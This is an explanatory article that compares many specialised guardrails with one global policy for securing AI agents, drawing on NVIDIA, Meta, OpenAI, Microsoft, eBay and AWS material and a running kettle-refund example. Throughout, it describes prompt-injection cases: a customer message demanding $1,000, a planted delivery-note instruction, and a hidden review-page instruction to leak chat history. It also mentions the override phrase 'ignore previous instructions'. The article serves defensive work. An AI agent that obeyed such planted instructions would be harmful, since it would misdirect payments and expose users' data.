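# Many specialised guardrails or one global policy for securing AI agents

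## Guardrails and where they sit in an agent's workflow

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools, reads documents and databases, and sometimes hands part of a job to another agent. Companies that use agents for customer service, programming or office tasks usually surround them with guardrails, which are checks outside the agent's own model that can allow, change or block an input, an action or an output. Some companies use many narrow guardrails and place each one at a particular step. Others write one policy and apply it to everything their agents do. People in the field disagree about which arrangement protects better, and they often use the same terms to mean different things.

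### A refund, step by step

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a workflow as the sequence of steps that meets a user's goal. Its examples of work that suits agents include refund approval, because it involves exceptions and judgement.

For example, a shop might run its customer service this way. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. A planning agent reads the message and decides what to do. It asks a database agent to look up the order, and the database agent returns the order record and the shop's refund terms. The planning agent then calls a payment tool, an ordinary piece of software that sends $60 to the customer's card. Finally, an email agent tells her the money is on its way.

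Each agent in this chain runs a loop described in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026). The model receives the request and the context so far, picks a tool and fills in its parameters, gets the tool's output back, and then either calls another tool, asks the user a question or gives a final answer. The model only proposes each tool call and separate software executes it, so a guardrail can act in between. The paper's guardrail compares each proposed call with the user's request. For example, if a user complains about a $60 kettle, a $60 payment fits the request but a password reset on the same account does not.

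The refund produces six kinds of event that a guardrail can check.

| Event | In the refund workflow | One thing that can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User message | The customer asks for her $60 | The message tells the agent to ignore its rules and pay $1,000 |
| Retrieved document | The database agent fetches the refund terms | Someone has added a line to the terms telling agents to approve every claim |
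| Tool call | The planning agent proposes a payment | The amount is $600 |
| Tool result | The database returns the order record | The delivery-notes field, which customers fill in, holds an instruction to pay a different account |
| Message between agents | The database agent reports to the planning agent | The report leaves out that the shop has already refunded this order |
| Final reply | The email agent writes to the customer | The email contains another customer's address |

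Real agents have failed in similar ways. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, cites two cases. In EchoLeak, hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data, and in Amazon Q, legitimate tools were misused. The list also includes spoofed messages between agents, but without a specific incident.

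Other lists divide the workflow differently. Microsoft's Foundry platform supports four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) adds a checkpoint when an agent registers a new tool, and others for messages and handoffs between agents. A retrieved document often reaches the agent as a tool result, but NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* gives retrieval its own stage, where a check can discard untrusted passages before the model reads them.

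### What a guardrail is, and how it fails

A guardrail works from outside the agent's model, so an instruction in the agent's own prompt, such as "never refund more than the order value", does not count as one here. The instruction depends on the model following it, and Microsoft points out that it sits in the same stream of text as whatever an attacker has managed to insert.

The simplest guardrail is a rule-based check, which uses code or a pattern rather than a trained model and always gives the same verdict on the same input. For example, a check might block any payment larger than the order total. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) applies such checks to proposed tool calls. If a call lacks a user ID, the check reports this to the agent, which can revise the call and retry up to a set limit. After that, the check permanently blocks the call and alerts a person.

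A pattern can't reliably detect whether a delivery note contains an instruction aimed at the agent, because there are endless ways to phrase one. A company can instead use a guard model, which is trained to judge text or actions against a policy. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers moved to models trained on labelled safety data because rules, though transparent and efficient to run, generalise poorly. A specialised guard is a guard model for one kind of risk or one component of the workflow, such as a model that only looks for planted instructions in database results. A general guard is one model meant to cover every risk and every component.

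A guardrail can return more than a yes or no, and Kachuee and colleagues use four verdicts. In the shop, a $60 refund on a $60 order would get "allow". A payment call with the wrong order number might get "reflection", which sends the agent feedback so it can correct itself. A $900 refund could call for "confirmation" from a person, and OpenAI also lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight. A payment to an unknown account would get "block".

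Most of these guardrails are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a message, document or tool result to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The $1,000 demand in the customer's message is a direct injection, and the planted delivery note is an indirect one. Red Hat traces the weakness to language models receiving the developer's instructions and outside data as a single stream of text, with no built-in way to tell the two apart. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the term more broadly, as any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, with or without an attacker, including text that no human can see. OWASP's August 2026 list put prompt injection first for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), although recorded incidents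 remain few.

Three rates measure how well guardrails work. To see how they differ, suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund messages, 40 of which contain an injection, and one guardrail inspects them all.

- The guardrail stops 30 of the 40 attacks and lets 10 through. Its miss rate, the share of harmful events that it lets through, is 25%.
- It also stops 24 of the 960 honest messages. Its false-block rate, the share of harmless events that it stops, is 2.5%.
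- Of the 10 attacks that get through, the planning agent disregards 4 and pays out on 6. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal, is 6 in 40, or 15%.

Honest customers far outnumber attackers, so even with a false-block rate of 2.5%, 24 of the 54 blocked messages (44%) came from people with a fair claim.

The miss rate measures only the guardrail, while the attack success rate measures the whole system, including the agent's own resistance to attacks. Readers can learn little about a guardrail from the attack success rate unless the tester also reports the rate without the guardrail. A guardrail that blocked every message would bring the attack success rate to zero, but the agent could no longer do its job. Kachuee and colleagues therefore compare guarded agents with unguarded ones and also measure success on harmless tasks. To pass, the guarded agents must score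 no lower on these tasks than the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the unguarded ones.

### Where the check runs

A company can truthfully report that its agents have guardrails even when the riskiest step has none. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, input guardrails in its software kit for building agents run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Tool guardrails run only on the tools to which the developer attaches them. In the shop, guardrails would therefore check the customer's message and the closing email, but not the payment unless someone attaches one to the payment tool.

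Foundry has a similar trap, because a guardrail on an agent completely replaces the guardrail on the model underneath it. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail scans only user input and output for violent content. Foundry then doesn't scan that agent's tool calls or tool responses for violent content, whatever the model's settings were.

Some designers choose a single checkpoint. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) puts its guardrail immediately before the final reply, on the grounds that a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls and checking each one would slow the agent too much. The guardrail can then use the full record of the run, including every call and result. In the refund workflow, it could hold back an email containing the wrong address, but the payment tool would already have paid.

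OpenAI also offers a guardrails library that places each check according to the risk it covers. It checks for prompt injection before and after every tool call, but checks for personal data and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) only at the agent's input and output.

### Three meanings of "a single global policy"

"One global policy" can mean one set of written rules that governs every agent and every step, one guard model that produces every verdict, or one enforcement point that all traffic passes through. A company can have any of these without the other two.

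Microsoft's Agent Control Specification illustrates the use of a single policy text on its own. A company writes one file that sets which rules apply at eight points in an agent's run, from startup to shutdown, and agents built on different software frameworks load that file. In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not write to anyone outside the company. The rule is a few lines of code, and host programs in Python and Node return the same verdict on the same message. The example uses no guard model, and it has no central checkpoint because each host enforces the verdict itself.

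One guard model can also work from many policy texts. The guard in *RePolicy* (2026) receives the complete record of an agent's run and a short description of the scope of each policy in a library. It selects the policies that seem to apply, up to five in one call, and retrieves their full text before producing a rationale and a label of "safe" or "unsafe". The shop could keep its refund, privacy and email rules in separate documents under separate owners and still run a single guard, and it could decide separately where to enforce the label.

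The usual tool for enforcing rules at one point is a gateway, a program that carries agents' calls to models and tools. TrueFoundry sells one that attaches rules to the target of a call, so they cover every agent that calls it without per-agent set-up. The shop could put a strict limit on amounts in front of the payment tool and an injection detector on the results from the order database, so that one checkpoint applies two policies through two different guardrails. A gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. A similar product, agentgateway (2026), directly covers four of the eight points in Microsoft's scheme, the ones before and after each model call and each tool call. TrueFoundry's gateway also skips output checks on streamed replies, because those checks need the complete text.

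Much of the apparent disagreement comes from mixing up these meanings. Microsoft advises Foundry users to tailor guardrails to each agent rather than apply a single default, and its Agent Control Specification is meant to give security teams one place to write and audit policy. These are compatible because one file can hold different rules for different agents. Kachuee and colleagues call their framework unified, but it has a separate charter for each agent, which fixes that agent's role, permitted message formats and capabilities. The agents share the control layer and the set of four verdicts.

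### Stacks and routers

A company with several guards must also decide which of them inspect a given event. In a stack, every guard inspects the event and any one can block it. OpenAI illustrates this with a refund agent, where a relevance check, a safety classifier, a moderation service and fixed rules all screen an incoming message that demands $1,000. A stack lets a harmful event through only if every guard misses it, but it blocks a harmless event if even one guard wrongly flags it.

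A router is a model that sends each event only to the relevant specialised guards. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a router that chooses among five guards, called experts, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. If a customer threatens the courier and also tells the agent to pay her twice, the router should pick the physical-harm and agent-safety experts. Each chosen expert returns the violations it finds in its domain, or "none", and the system combines their findings. If a message looks harmless, the router can choose no expert, which the researchers call the null route. This saves work on most honest requests, but an attack that the router mistakes for an ordinary complaint reaches no expert.

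The agent-level checks of Kachuee and colleagues fall between the two designs. Each guard comes with a list of the event types it handles, and plain code matches events to guards. The order record goes to the guard that checks tool results for injections, and the payment call goes to the guard that checks whether the user's intent supports an action. Looking up the order changes nothing, so it skips the intent check. The matched guards run in parallel, and the strictest verdict applies.

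The dispute is over which design a company should rely on. Advocates of specialised guards argue that risks differ too much from step to step for one set of rules or one model to handle, and that, as NVIDIA puts it, "general global policies" leave gaps. Their opponents say that protection spread over many guards becomes inconsistent and hard to audit, and that a single policy, enforced where possible by one model or one gateway, protects an agent system more reliably.

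## The case for several small specialised guards

NVIDIA argued for specialised guards on 16 January 2025, when it released three guard models for AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases microservices to safeguard AI agents* (2025). It said that several lightweight, specialised models can cover the gaps that general policies may leave, and that a one-size-fits-all approach doesn't properly secure complex agent workflows, but it gave no example of a gap. Kari Briski, an NVIDIA vice president, came closer to giving one in a press briefing covered by VentureBeat's *Nvidia boosts agentic AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*. She described a retail assistant with at least three agents and said developers have to put guardrails on each one.

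NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells both the software and the chips (GPUs) that guard models run on. Its guardrails toolkit is free and open source, but a licence for the packaged models cost $4,500 a year per GPU at launch, according to VentureBeat. A company that hosts the three guards and its main model itself needs at least four GPUs, one per model, according to NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*. At the launch price, the licences would cost $18,000 a year, three quarters of it for the guards.

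### What the three models do

The content safety model checks for harmful text. Its input is a user's message, with or without the agent's reply, and a list of 23 categories such as threats, privacy, fraud and malware. It rates the message and any reply separately as "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories that either one violates. If the customer with the broken kettle threatened to burn down the warehouse, the model should rate her message unsafe and name "Threat".

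NVIDIA built this guard by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters, on about 30,000 prompts and responses. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh and Varshney, 2025) describes the dataset they come from, which has 34,248 samples of people's exchanges with language models. People labelled the samples, and a "jury" of several language models helped judge whether the responses were safe.

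The topic control model reads the developer's written instruction on allowed topics and the conversation so far, then labels the latest user message "on-topic" or "off-topic". The shop might allow questions about orders and refunds but not about other companies' products. According to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control*, the company fine-tuned the same Llama model for this job on 1,080 machine-written conversations that follow 540 instructions. Each conversation comes with about four off-topic messages.

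The jailbreak detector is much simpler. A separate model first converts the user's message into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then returns a yes-or-no label and a confidence score. The three public datasets listed in NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* contain about 1,850 jailbreak attempts and 6,400 harmless prompts. NVIDIA removed duplicates and generated more attacks with its own testing tool, which may explain why VentureBeat reported 17,000 jailbreaks. On JailbreakHub, a public test collection, the detector missed 4.35% of jailbreaks and wrongly blocked 0.42% of harmless prompts. NVIDIA validated it only on English prompts.

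NVIDIA has since renamed the content safety model Llama Nemotron Safety Guard. NVIDIA's tutorial *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* pairs version 3 of that model with the original topic control model.

### How the toolkit attaches guards to an agent

Developers connect these models to an agent through NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit, which reached version 0.24.1 according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The toolkit calls each check a "rail". Developers list the guard models and the rails that run at each stage in a configuration file. Input rails check the user's message before it reaches the main model, and output rails check the main model's answer. Retrieval rails check passages from a document store, and execution rails check the inputs and outputs of tools. Dialog rails guide the conversation.

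In the shop, the file could assign all three models to the customer's message and the content safety model to the closing email. It could also add a sensitive-data check on the retrieved refund terms and a check on the payment tool's input. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* has entries for checks on retrieved text and tools.

Rails run one after another by default. If the developer turns on parallel mode, all the rails at a stage start together and the first to block cancels the rest, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.rails_manager*. The customer then waits about as long as the slowest check takes, rather than for all of them in turn. Parallel mode doesn't suit a rail that rewrites text, such as one that masks card numbers, because the other rails might read the message before the change. NVIDIA's faster engine therefore runs every rail in sequence if any of them rewrites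 content.

The toolkit can also start generating the answer while the input rails are still running, and discard it if a rail blocks the message. In the example in NVIDIA's *Speculative Generation*, 2% of requests are unsafe. For the other 98%, generating the answer during the input checks hides their delay from the user. In exchange, the company pays for the text it discards.

The three models from 2025 cover less of an agent's work than the announcement suggests. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, the built-in topic control and jailbreak rails run only on input, and the content safety rail runs on input and output. The delivery note with a planted instruction arrives as a tool result, so all three would miss it unless the developer sent that text to a guard separately. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes an address where an agent can send tool results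 or retrieved passages for checking. Red Hat also promotes an integration in which developers define the rails once and enforce them across different agents' tool calls. That is a single written policy in the sense of the previous section, so the same toolkit can support either approach.

### NVIDIA's test of stacked guards

NVIDIA claims on its product page that five guardrails improved policy compliance by up to 1.4 times in a test and added half a second of delay. It doesn't name the guardrails, the test data or the baseline. The note under the chart describes fine-tuning a Llama model on eight GPUs, which has no obvious connection to guardrails.

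NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a more detailed test. NVIDIA tested a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents, using 215 interactions from an in-house dataset. About a tenth of the interactions had more than one turn, and each specified the behaviour that the company's policies called for, such as a refusal. NVIDIA recommends using a language model to judge the answers and having people check a sample of its verdicts. The baseline was the chatbot's main model, Llama 3.1 70B, with a written instruction and no guardrails.

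| Guardrails | Policy violations detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.91 s |
| Content safety on input and output | 83.0% | 1.29 s |
| The same, plus jailbreak detection | 89.1% | 1.36 s |
| The same, plus topic control | 98.9% | 1.44 s |

The full stack cut failures from about one in four to one in ninety. It slowed the average response by 0.53 seconds, or 58%, and the content safety checks accounted for 0.38 seconds of that.

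These results show that three guards are better than none for this chatbot, but not that three specialised guards are better than one general guard, because NVIDIA didn't test a general guard. The largest gain came when NVIDIA added topic control, but a general guard with the same topic rules might have achieved the same gain. NVIDIA also reported no false-block rate, so a reader can't tell how many reasonable questions the stack refused. The chatbot called no tools, and the attacks came from a fixed dataset, so nobody tried to get around the guards. If an agent makes several model calls per request, the delay could also occur several times.

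### LlamaFirewall

Meta published a second design, which checks more of an agent's work. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source, three-part system that Meta uses in production.

PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that checks user messages and tool results for explicit jailbreak techniques, such as a demand to ignore previous instructions. AlignmentCheck prompts a large language model after each action the agent takes. The model receives the user's original goal, the earlier steps and the latest action, and judges whether the action clearly departs from the goal. CodeShield is a rule-based check for insecure patterns in code the agent writes.

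In one example from the LlamaFirewall paper, a travel-planning agent reads a review page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an attacker's website. If PromptGuard detects the instruction, the system drops the page before the agent uses it. If PromptGuard misses it and the agent begins to summarise the chat history, AlignmentCheck should detect that this has nothing to do with planning a holiday and stop the run before any request goes to the attacker's website.

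Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two injection defences on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 realistic tasks with attacks planted in tool results. They applied the defences to recorded runs from ten language models.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

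The combination stopped about 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded, and the agents completed about 10% fewer tasks. All the attacks used the same style of injection, and because the runs were recordings, no attacker could adapt to the guards.

The case for designs like these depends on five premises, and critics can dispute each of them.

### Premise 1: different risks need different decision boundaries

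A guard's decision boundary separates what it allows from what it blocks, and the right boundary depends on the risk. A polite question about another shop's kettles is harmless but off-topic, so a content safety guard would allow it and a topic guard would block it. A planted instruction to change a bank account can also be polite, so a content safety guard may miss it. Mo and colleagues divided the work by risk in their router, which has five experts.

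Meta's experience with PromptGuard offers some support for narrower guards. The first version was meant to detect both jailbreaks and subtler attempts to change an agent's goal. It flagged too many harmless texts because it had no information about the user's goal or the application's purpose. Chennabasappa and colleagues narrowed the second version to explicit jailbreaks. At settings where each version flagged 1% of harmless English prompts, the share of attacks caught rose from 21.2% to 97.5%. They also changed the training data and the training method, so the narrower scope may account for only part of the gain.

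A critic would reply that one model can apply many boundaries if it reads the relevant policy along with the text. NVIDIA has moved in this direction. *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* describes a single model that handles content safety and topic-following, and accepts a policy written by the user. In June 2026 NVIDIA combined that ability with its image-and-text safety model in one 4-billion-parameter guard, half the size of either Llama-based guard from 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), on a benchmark of custom policies the new guard scored 0.91 out of 1 on general safety, 0.90 on prompt injection, 0.86 on tax rules and 0.84 on finance rules. NVIDIA published no scores for its older guards on the same benchmark.

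To settle the point, a tester would train one general guard and a set of specialised guards of the same total size on the same data, then compare their miss rates at the same false-block rate.

### Premise 2: small models are fast enough to run at every step

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, so even a short delay at each step adds up. The smaller PromptGuard 2 has 22 million parameters and takes 19 milliseconds to process about a page of text on a data-centre GPU, and the larger one takes 92 milliseconds. CodeShield finishes about 90% of its scans in under 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA's jailbreak detector can run without a GPU, according to the company's *Support Matrix*. Briski told reporters that developers used to rely on larger language models as guards, which slowed their systems.

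However, some checks seem to need a large model. With Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's largest models at the time, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of the attacks in Meta's own test and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless runs. Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters also stopped attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but they blocked so much legitimate work that the agents became far less useful. In one recorded run, two consecutive checks by Maverick took 0.9 and 1.5 seconds. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend the full check for high-security uses, and they are exploring ways to run it only at risky moments or to train a smaller model to imitate the large one.

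Small models are fast enough for spotting known attack phrases, but judging whether an action serves the user's goal still took a large model in these tests. A small model that matched Maverick's miss rate and false-block rate would remove most of this objection. The comparison should cover whole tasks and report the total time added and the share of tasks completed, because a fast guard that blocks legitimate work makes an agent slower overall.

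### Premise 3: one guard may catch what another misses

PromptGuard 2 scans incoming text and AlignmentCheck monitors the agent's actions, so an attack that avoids suspicious phrases can still be caught if it makes the agent act oddly. Adding PromptGuard to AlignmentCheck lowered the attack success rate from 2.9% to 1.8%. One guard can also protect another. An attacker might write text meant to fool the model behind AlignmentCheck, so Meta keeps raw tool results away from that model and has PromptGuard scan its inputs first.

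Guards with a common origin may fail on the same inputs, though. NVIDIA built its content safety and topic control models from the same Llama model. Even Meta's two guards, which work very differently, missed the same attacks slightly more often than chance would predict. Of the attacks that succeeded without guardrails, PromptGuard let through 43% and AlignmentCheck 16%. If these misses were unrelated, the two together would have let through about 7%, for an attack success rate of 1.2%. The measured rate was about 50% higher. Each guard also adds its own false blocks, which is one reason the agents with both guards completed the fewest tasks.

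A tester could check whether the guards tend to fail on the same events by recording each guard's verdict on every event and calculating how strongly their failures correlate. Some of the test attacks should come from people who know which guards are in place, because guards that miss different accidental cases may still all miss an attack designed to get past them.

### Premise 4: a new threat needs only a new guard

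When a new kind of attack appears, a company with separate guards can add a guard for it and leave the others alone. In LlamaFirewall, a developer can add a scanner by writing a text pattern or a prompt. NeMo Guardrails comes with 33 built-in rails, many from other companies, which a developer switches on in the configuration file. A company with one general guard may have to retrain it, and the retrained guard could do worse on risks it used to handle well.

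But whoever adds a guard to the configuration file also has to collect examples of the new threat, decide how sensitive the guard should be and check how often it blocks honest users. NVIDIA employed an average of twelve people for six months to label data for its content safety work. The connection between a guard and the toolkit that runs it can also fail. Before version 0.24.0, NeMo Guardrails could count a content safety check as successful even when it failed to read the verdict, and version 0.24.1 fixed a problem reading the verdicts of NVIDIA's newest guard.

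Some general guards may not need retraining. The content safety model accepts new risk categories in its instructions, and Nemotron 3.5 accepts a whole new policy. A company could respond to a new refund scam by adding a paragraph to the policy, although the guard won't necessarily detect violations of the new rule.

A fair trial would use a threat that appeared after both kinds of guard had finished training. One team would build a specialised guard for it, and another would edit the general guard's policy. The tester would then compare the days and labelled examples each team needed, and the miss and false-block rates on both the new threat and the old ones.

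### Premise 5: a guard for one component knows what is normal there

A $600 refund would be unusual for a shop that sells kettles but normal for one that sells jewellery. A guard on the payment tool could learn the shop's usual refund amounts, and a guard on the order database could learn that delivery notes rarely mention bank accounts. Either guard might flag something that a general guard would let through.

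Neither NVIDIA nor Meta has tested this directly. Their guards each specialise in a type of risk, and most of them would work the same way in any company. Topic control comes closest, because the developer describes what is normal. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* contrasts topic control with guards that apply a fixed list of harms. But the description covers a whole conversation, and the guard gets no information from the tools or databases behind it.

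Critics of specialised guards can point to Meta's results, in which AlignmentCheck stopped most attacks using the same prompt for every agent. Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that most agents work towards a fixed goal through a series of actions, so checking the actions against the goal requires little specialist knowledge. AlignmentCheck also receives the agent's earlier steps, which a guard on a single component doesn't. The payment guard might approve a $60 refund because the amount is normal, even though an earlier step showed that the shop had already refunded the order. Normal orders also change, so a guard trained on last year's orders could block honest customers when the shop starts selling espresso machines.

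A useful experiment would run one guard model twice on the same component, once with that component's rules and past records and once without them. The attacks should include some that are visible within the component and others that are visible only across several steps. Changing the shop's products or refund terms partway through the test would also show how quickly the local knowledge goes out of date.

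## The case for one policy applied everywhere

Advocates of a single policy first argue that it makes rules consistent. Suppose the kettle shop forbids its agents to reveal customers' personal data, and each team builds its own guard for that rule. The email team's guard treats a delivery address as personal data, while the database team's guard looks only for card numbers and passwords. Both teams think they have followed the rule, yet the database agent can still reveal another customer's address. With one policy, the shop defines personal data once and applies that definition at every step.

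Upkeep gets easier for the same reason. If the shop finds that its guards miss addresses in photos of parcel labels, one edit fixes it for every agent. With separate guards, someone has to find, change and retest each one that covers personal data. Investigations get simpler too. When a customer asks why an agent released her address on 3 March, the shop can look up the version of the policy in force that day and search a single log of verdicts.

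Coverage may matter more than either of these. When each team attaches its own guardrails, a payment tool that someone forgets has no protection. A central guardrail covers every new agent from its first day, and a team that wants to opt out has to ask for an exemption.

A company can get these benefits without using a single guard model. One written policy provides consistency and easy upkeep, and one enforcement point provides coverage. A single log only requires every guard to report to the same place.

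### eBay's chain of separate checks

*Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes how eBay, where both authors work, replaced a chain of separate checks with one layer. The system writes summaries for payment disputes, in which a buyer contests a charge and the other side submits evidence such as tracking scans or a photo of the delivered parcel. It generates documents and does not choose its own tools as an agent would, but its checks resemble those on an agent's final reply.

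In the old system, a language model wrote one draft. One service then checked it for personal data and another moderated its content. If a check failed, either a person resolved the problem or the model tried again. Each call to a service added delay, and each failure added more. Different teams also implemented similar rules, such as what counts as a leak of personal data, slightly differently, and the differences grew over time. Engineers had to repeat every correction in each service.

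The new layer keeps the rules in one configuration, which staff can edit without changing code. It generates several drafts in parallel and gives each a compliance score, which is a weighted average of the checks:

C = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here g is how well the draft satisfies one check, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight eBay gives that check. If the best draft reaches a set threshold, the layer returns it. Otherwise it generates more drafts until time runs out, and a person reviews cases that stay below the threshold. Text extracted from images goes through the same checks as ordinary text.

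An average score can hide a serious failure. With ten equally weighted checks, a draft that reveals a home address but passes the other nine scores 90%. The same draft would fail in a stack of guards, any of which can block a draft. eBay can reduce this risk by giving the privacy check a heavy weight, but Sundar and Morabia don't publish the weights or the threshold.

They report that a typical run makes five attempts, finishes within 20 seconds and reaches 91% compliance. They give no comparable figures for the old chain, so their claims about speed and consistency rest on their description of the two systems.

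Sundar and Morabia compare how often eBay's side won disputes. With the new summaries it won 45.7% of 659 disputes, against 34.6% of 1,548 in a comparison group, but eBay didn't assign disputes to the groups at random. Fraud disputes, which are easier to win, made up 76% of the first group and only 46% of the second. If the comparison group had had the same mix, its win rate would have been about 43%, which leaves a gap of roughly 3 points instead of 11. The comparison group may not have used the old chain either, because Sundar and Morabia describe it only as an operational control.

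eBay's layer also still contains separate checks for personal data, moderation and format. What eBay unified was the rules, the scoring and the record of each decision.

### One model that takes any policy as input

A company that wants one guard model as well as one policy needs a model that can apply rules absent from its training data. OpenAI released two such models, both called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that a conventional classifier learns a policy only from thousands of examples that people labelled under it, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy together with the text to be checked, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could give it a definition of cheating, and a review site could give it a definition of a fake review.

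Policies in this form are also easy to share. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made policies that any developer can paste into the model's instructions.

gpt-oss-safeguard works less well as its policy grows, which is a drawback for a design meant to cover everything. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, very roughly a page, although the model can give reasonable results with 10,000. Each extra policy in the same prompt lowers accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, in which the larger model labelled a text correctly under all of them 46.3% of the time. gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, did slightly worse, at 43.2%.

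In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied where such models fail. They built 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots and wrote three policies for each. The easiest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next level has about 29, including exceptions that waive other rules and conditions that tighten them. The hardest has about 33, all written in invented terms so that a model can't rely on what it learned about safety in training. The models had to list exactly the rules that a conversation broke, either from the whole policy at once or by judging one rule at a time.

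| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules that interact | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

When rules interacted, the guard model was almost always wrong, but it was right in two cases out of five once it judged each rule separately. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, which supplied the relevant context for each rule. The method is also expensive, because checking one conversation against 29 rules takes 29 calls. Still, a company could keep one policy and one model and have software split the policy into pieces before the model sees it.

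These scores understate how useful the models would be as guardrails, because a guardrail that finds only one of six broken rules can block the conversation but scores zero here. An exact list of broken rules matters more for the audit argument, since to explain a refusal, a shop needs to know which rule the agent broke.

Newer guards apply the policies they are given to agents' actions as well as to conversations. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of agent runs, each paired with a policy of 1 to 100 rules. For some training examples, they kept the run and changed the policy so that the same action became a violation. For the shop, a $600 refund might be allowed under a $1,000 limit but forbidden under a $500 limit. For other examples, they kept the policy and changed what the agent did.

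Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, judged 89.5% of runs correctly on their own test, with a miss rate of 18% and a false-block rate of about 3%. Accuracy held up with long policies, at 88.4% for those with 51 to 100 rules. On DynaBench, a test with another team's rules, accuracy fell to 76.8%, the miss rate rose to 25% and the false-block rate to about 21%. The 8-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard, built by the team behind DynaBench, scored 80.1% on DynaBench and 64.1% on the test that Feng and colleagues built. Both guards accept any policy, but each was much more accurate on its own makers' test. A company should therefore test a general guard on its own rules before relying on published accuracy.

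Speed is another constraint. *LPG* (2026) found that guards ran more than ten times slower when they wrote out their reasoning, and proposes a compressed form of reasoning instead. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a single model that searches an editable tree of policies for the one that applies, then judges the event under it. On 7,033 test cases, it chose the right place in the tree 93.1% of the time and judged safety correctly 93.7% of the time, and the whole process took 240 milliseconds on average. Like *RePolicy*, this keeps the policy in one place without making the model read all of it for every event.

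OpenAI uses more than one model to protect its own products. It found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner, its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

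Using one guard for everything also gives attackers a single target. gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy in its system message and the text to judge in the user message, so whoever writes the text can address the guard directly. OpenAI tested whether a user message could make the two gpt-oss-safeguard models output a phrase that the system message had forbidden. The larger model resisted 73% of attempts and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general models OpenAI built them from. The models acted as chatbots in this test, a use OpenAI advises against, so the rates may differ when they work as guards.

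### One guardrail for a whole company

A company's security team can now enforce one guardrail on every call that any of the company's accounts makes to a language model through Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026).

AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes how to apply one guardrail across a company's accounts. The security team creates the guardrail in the company's management account and freezes a numbered version that other accounts can't edit. It then attaches that version to the whole organisation, a department or single accounts. Bedrock checks the input and output of every model call in those accounts, regardless of what the application's developers have done. The guardrail can include filters for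 harmful content, banned topics, specific words and sensitive information, and checks that an answer matches its source material.

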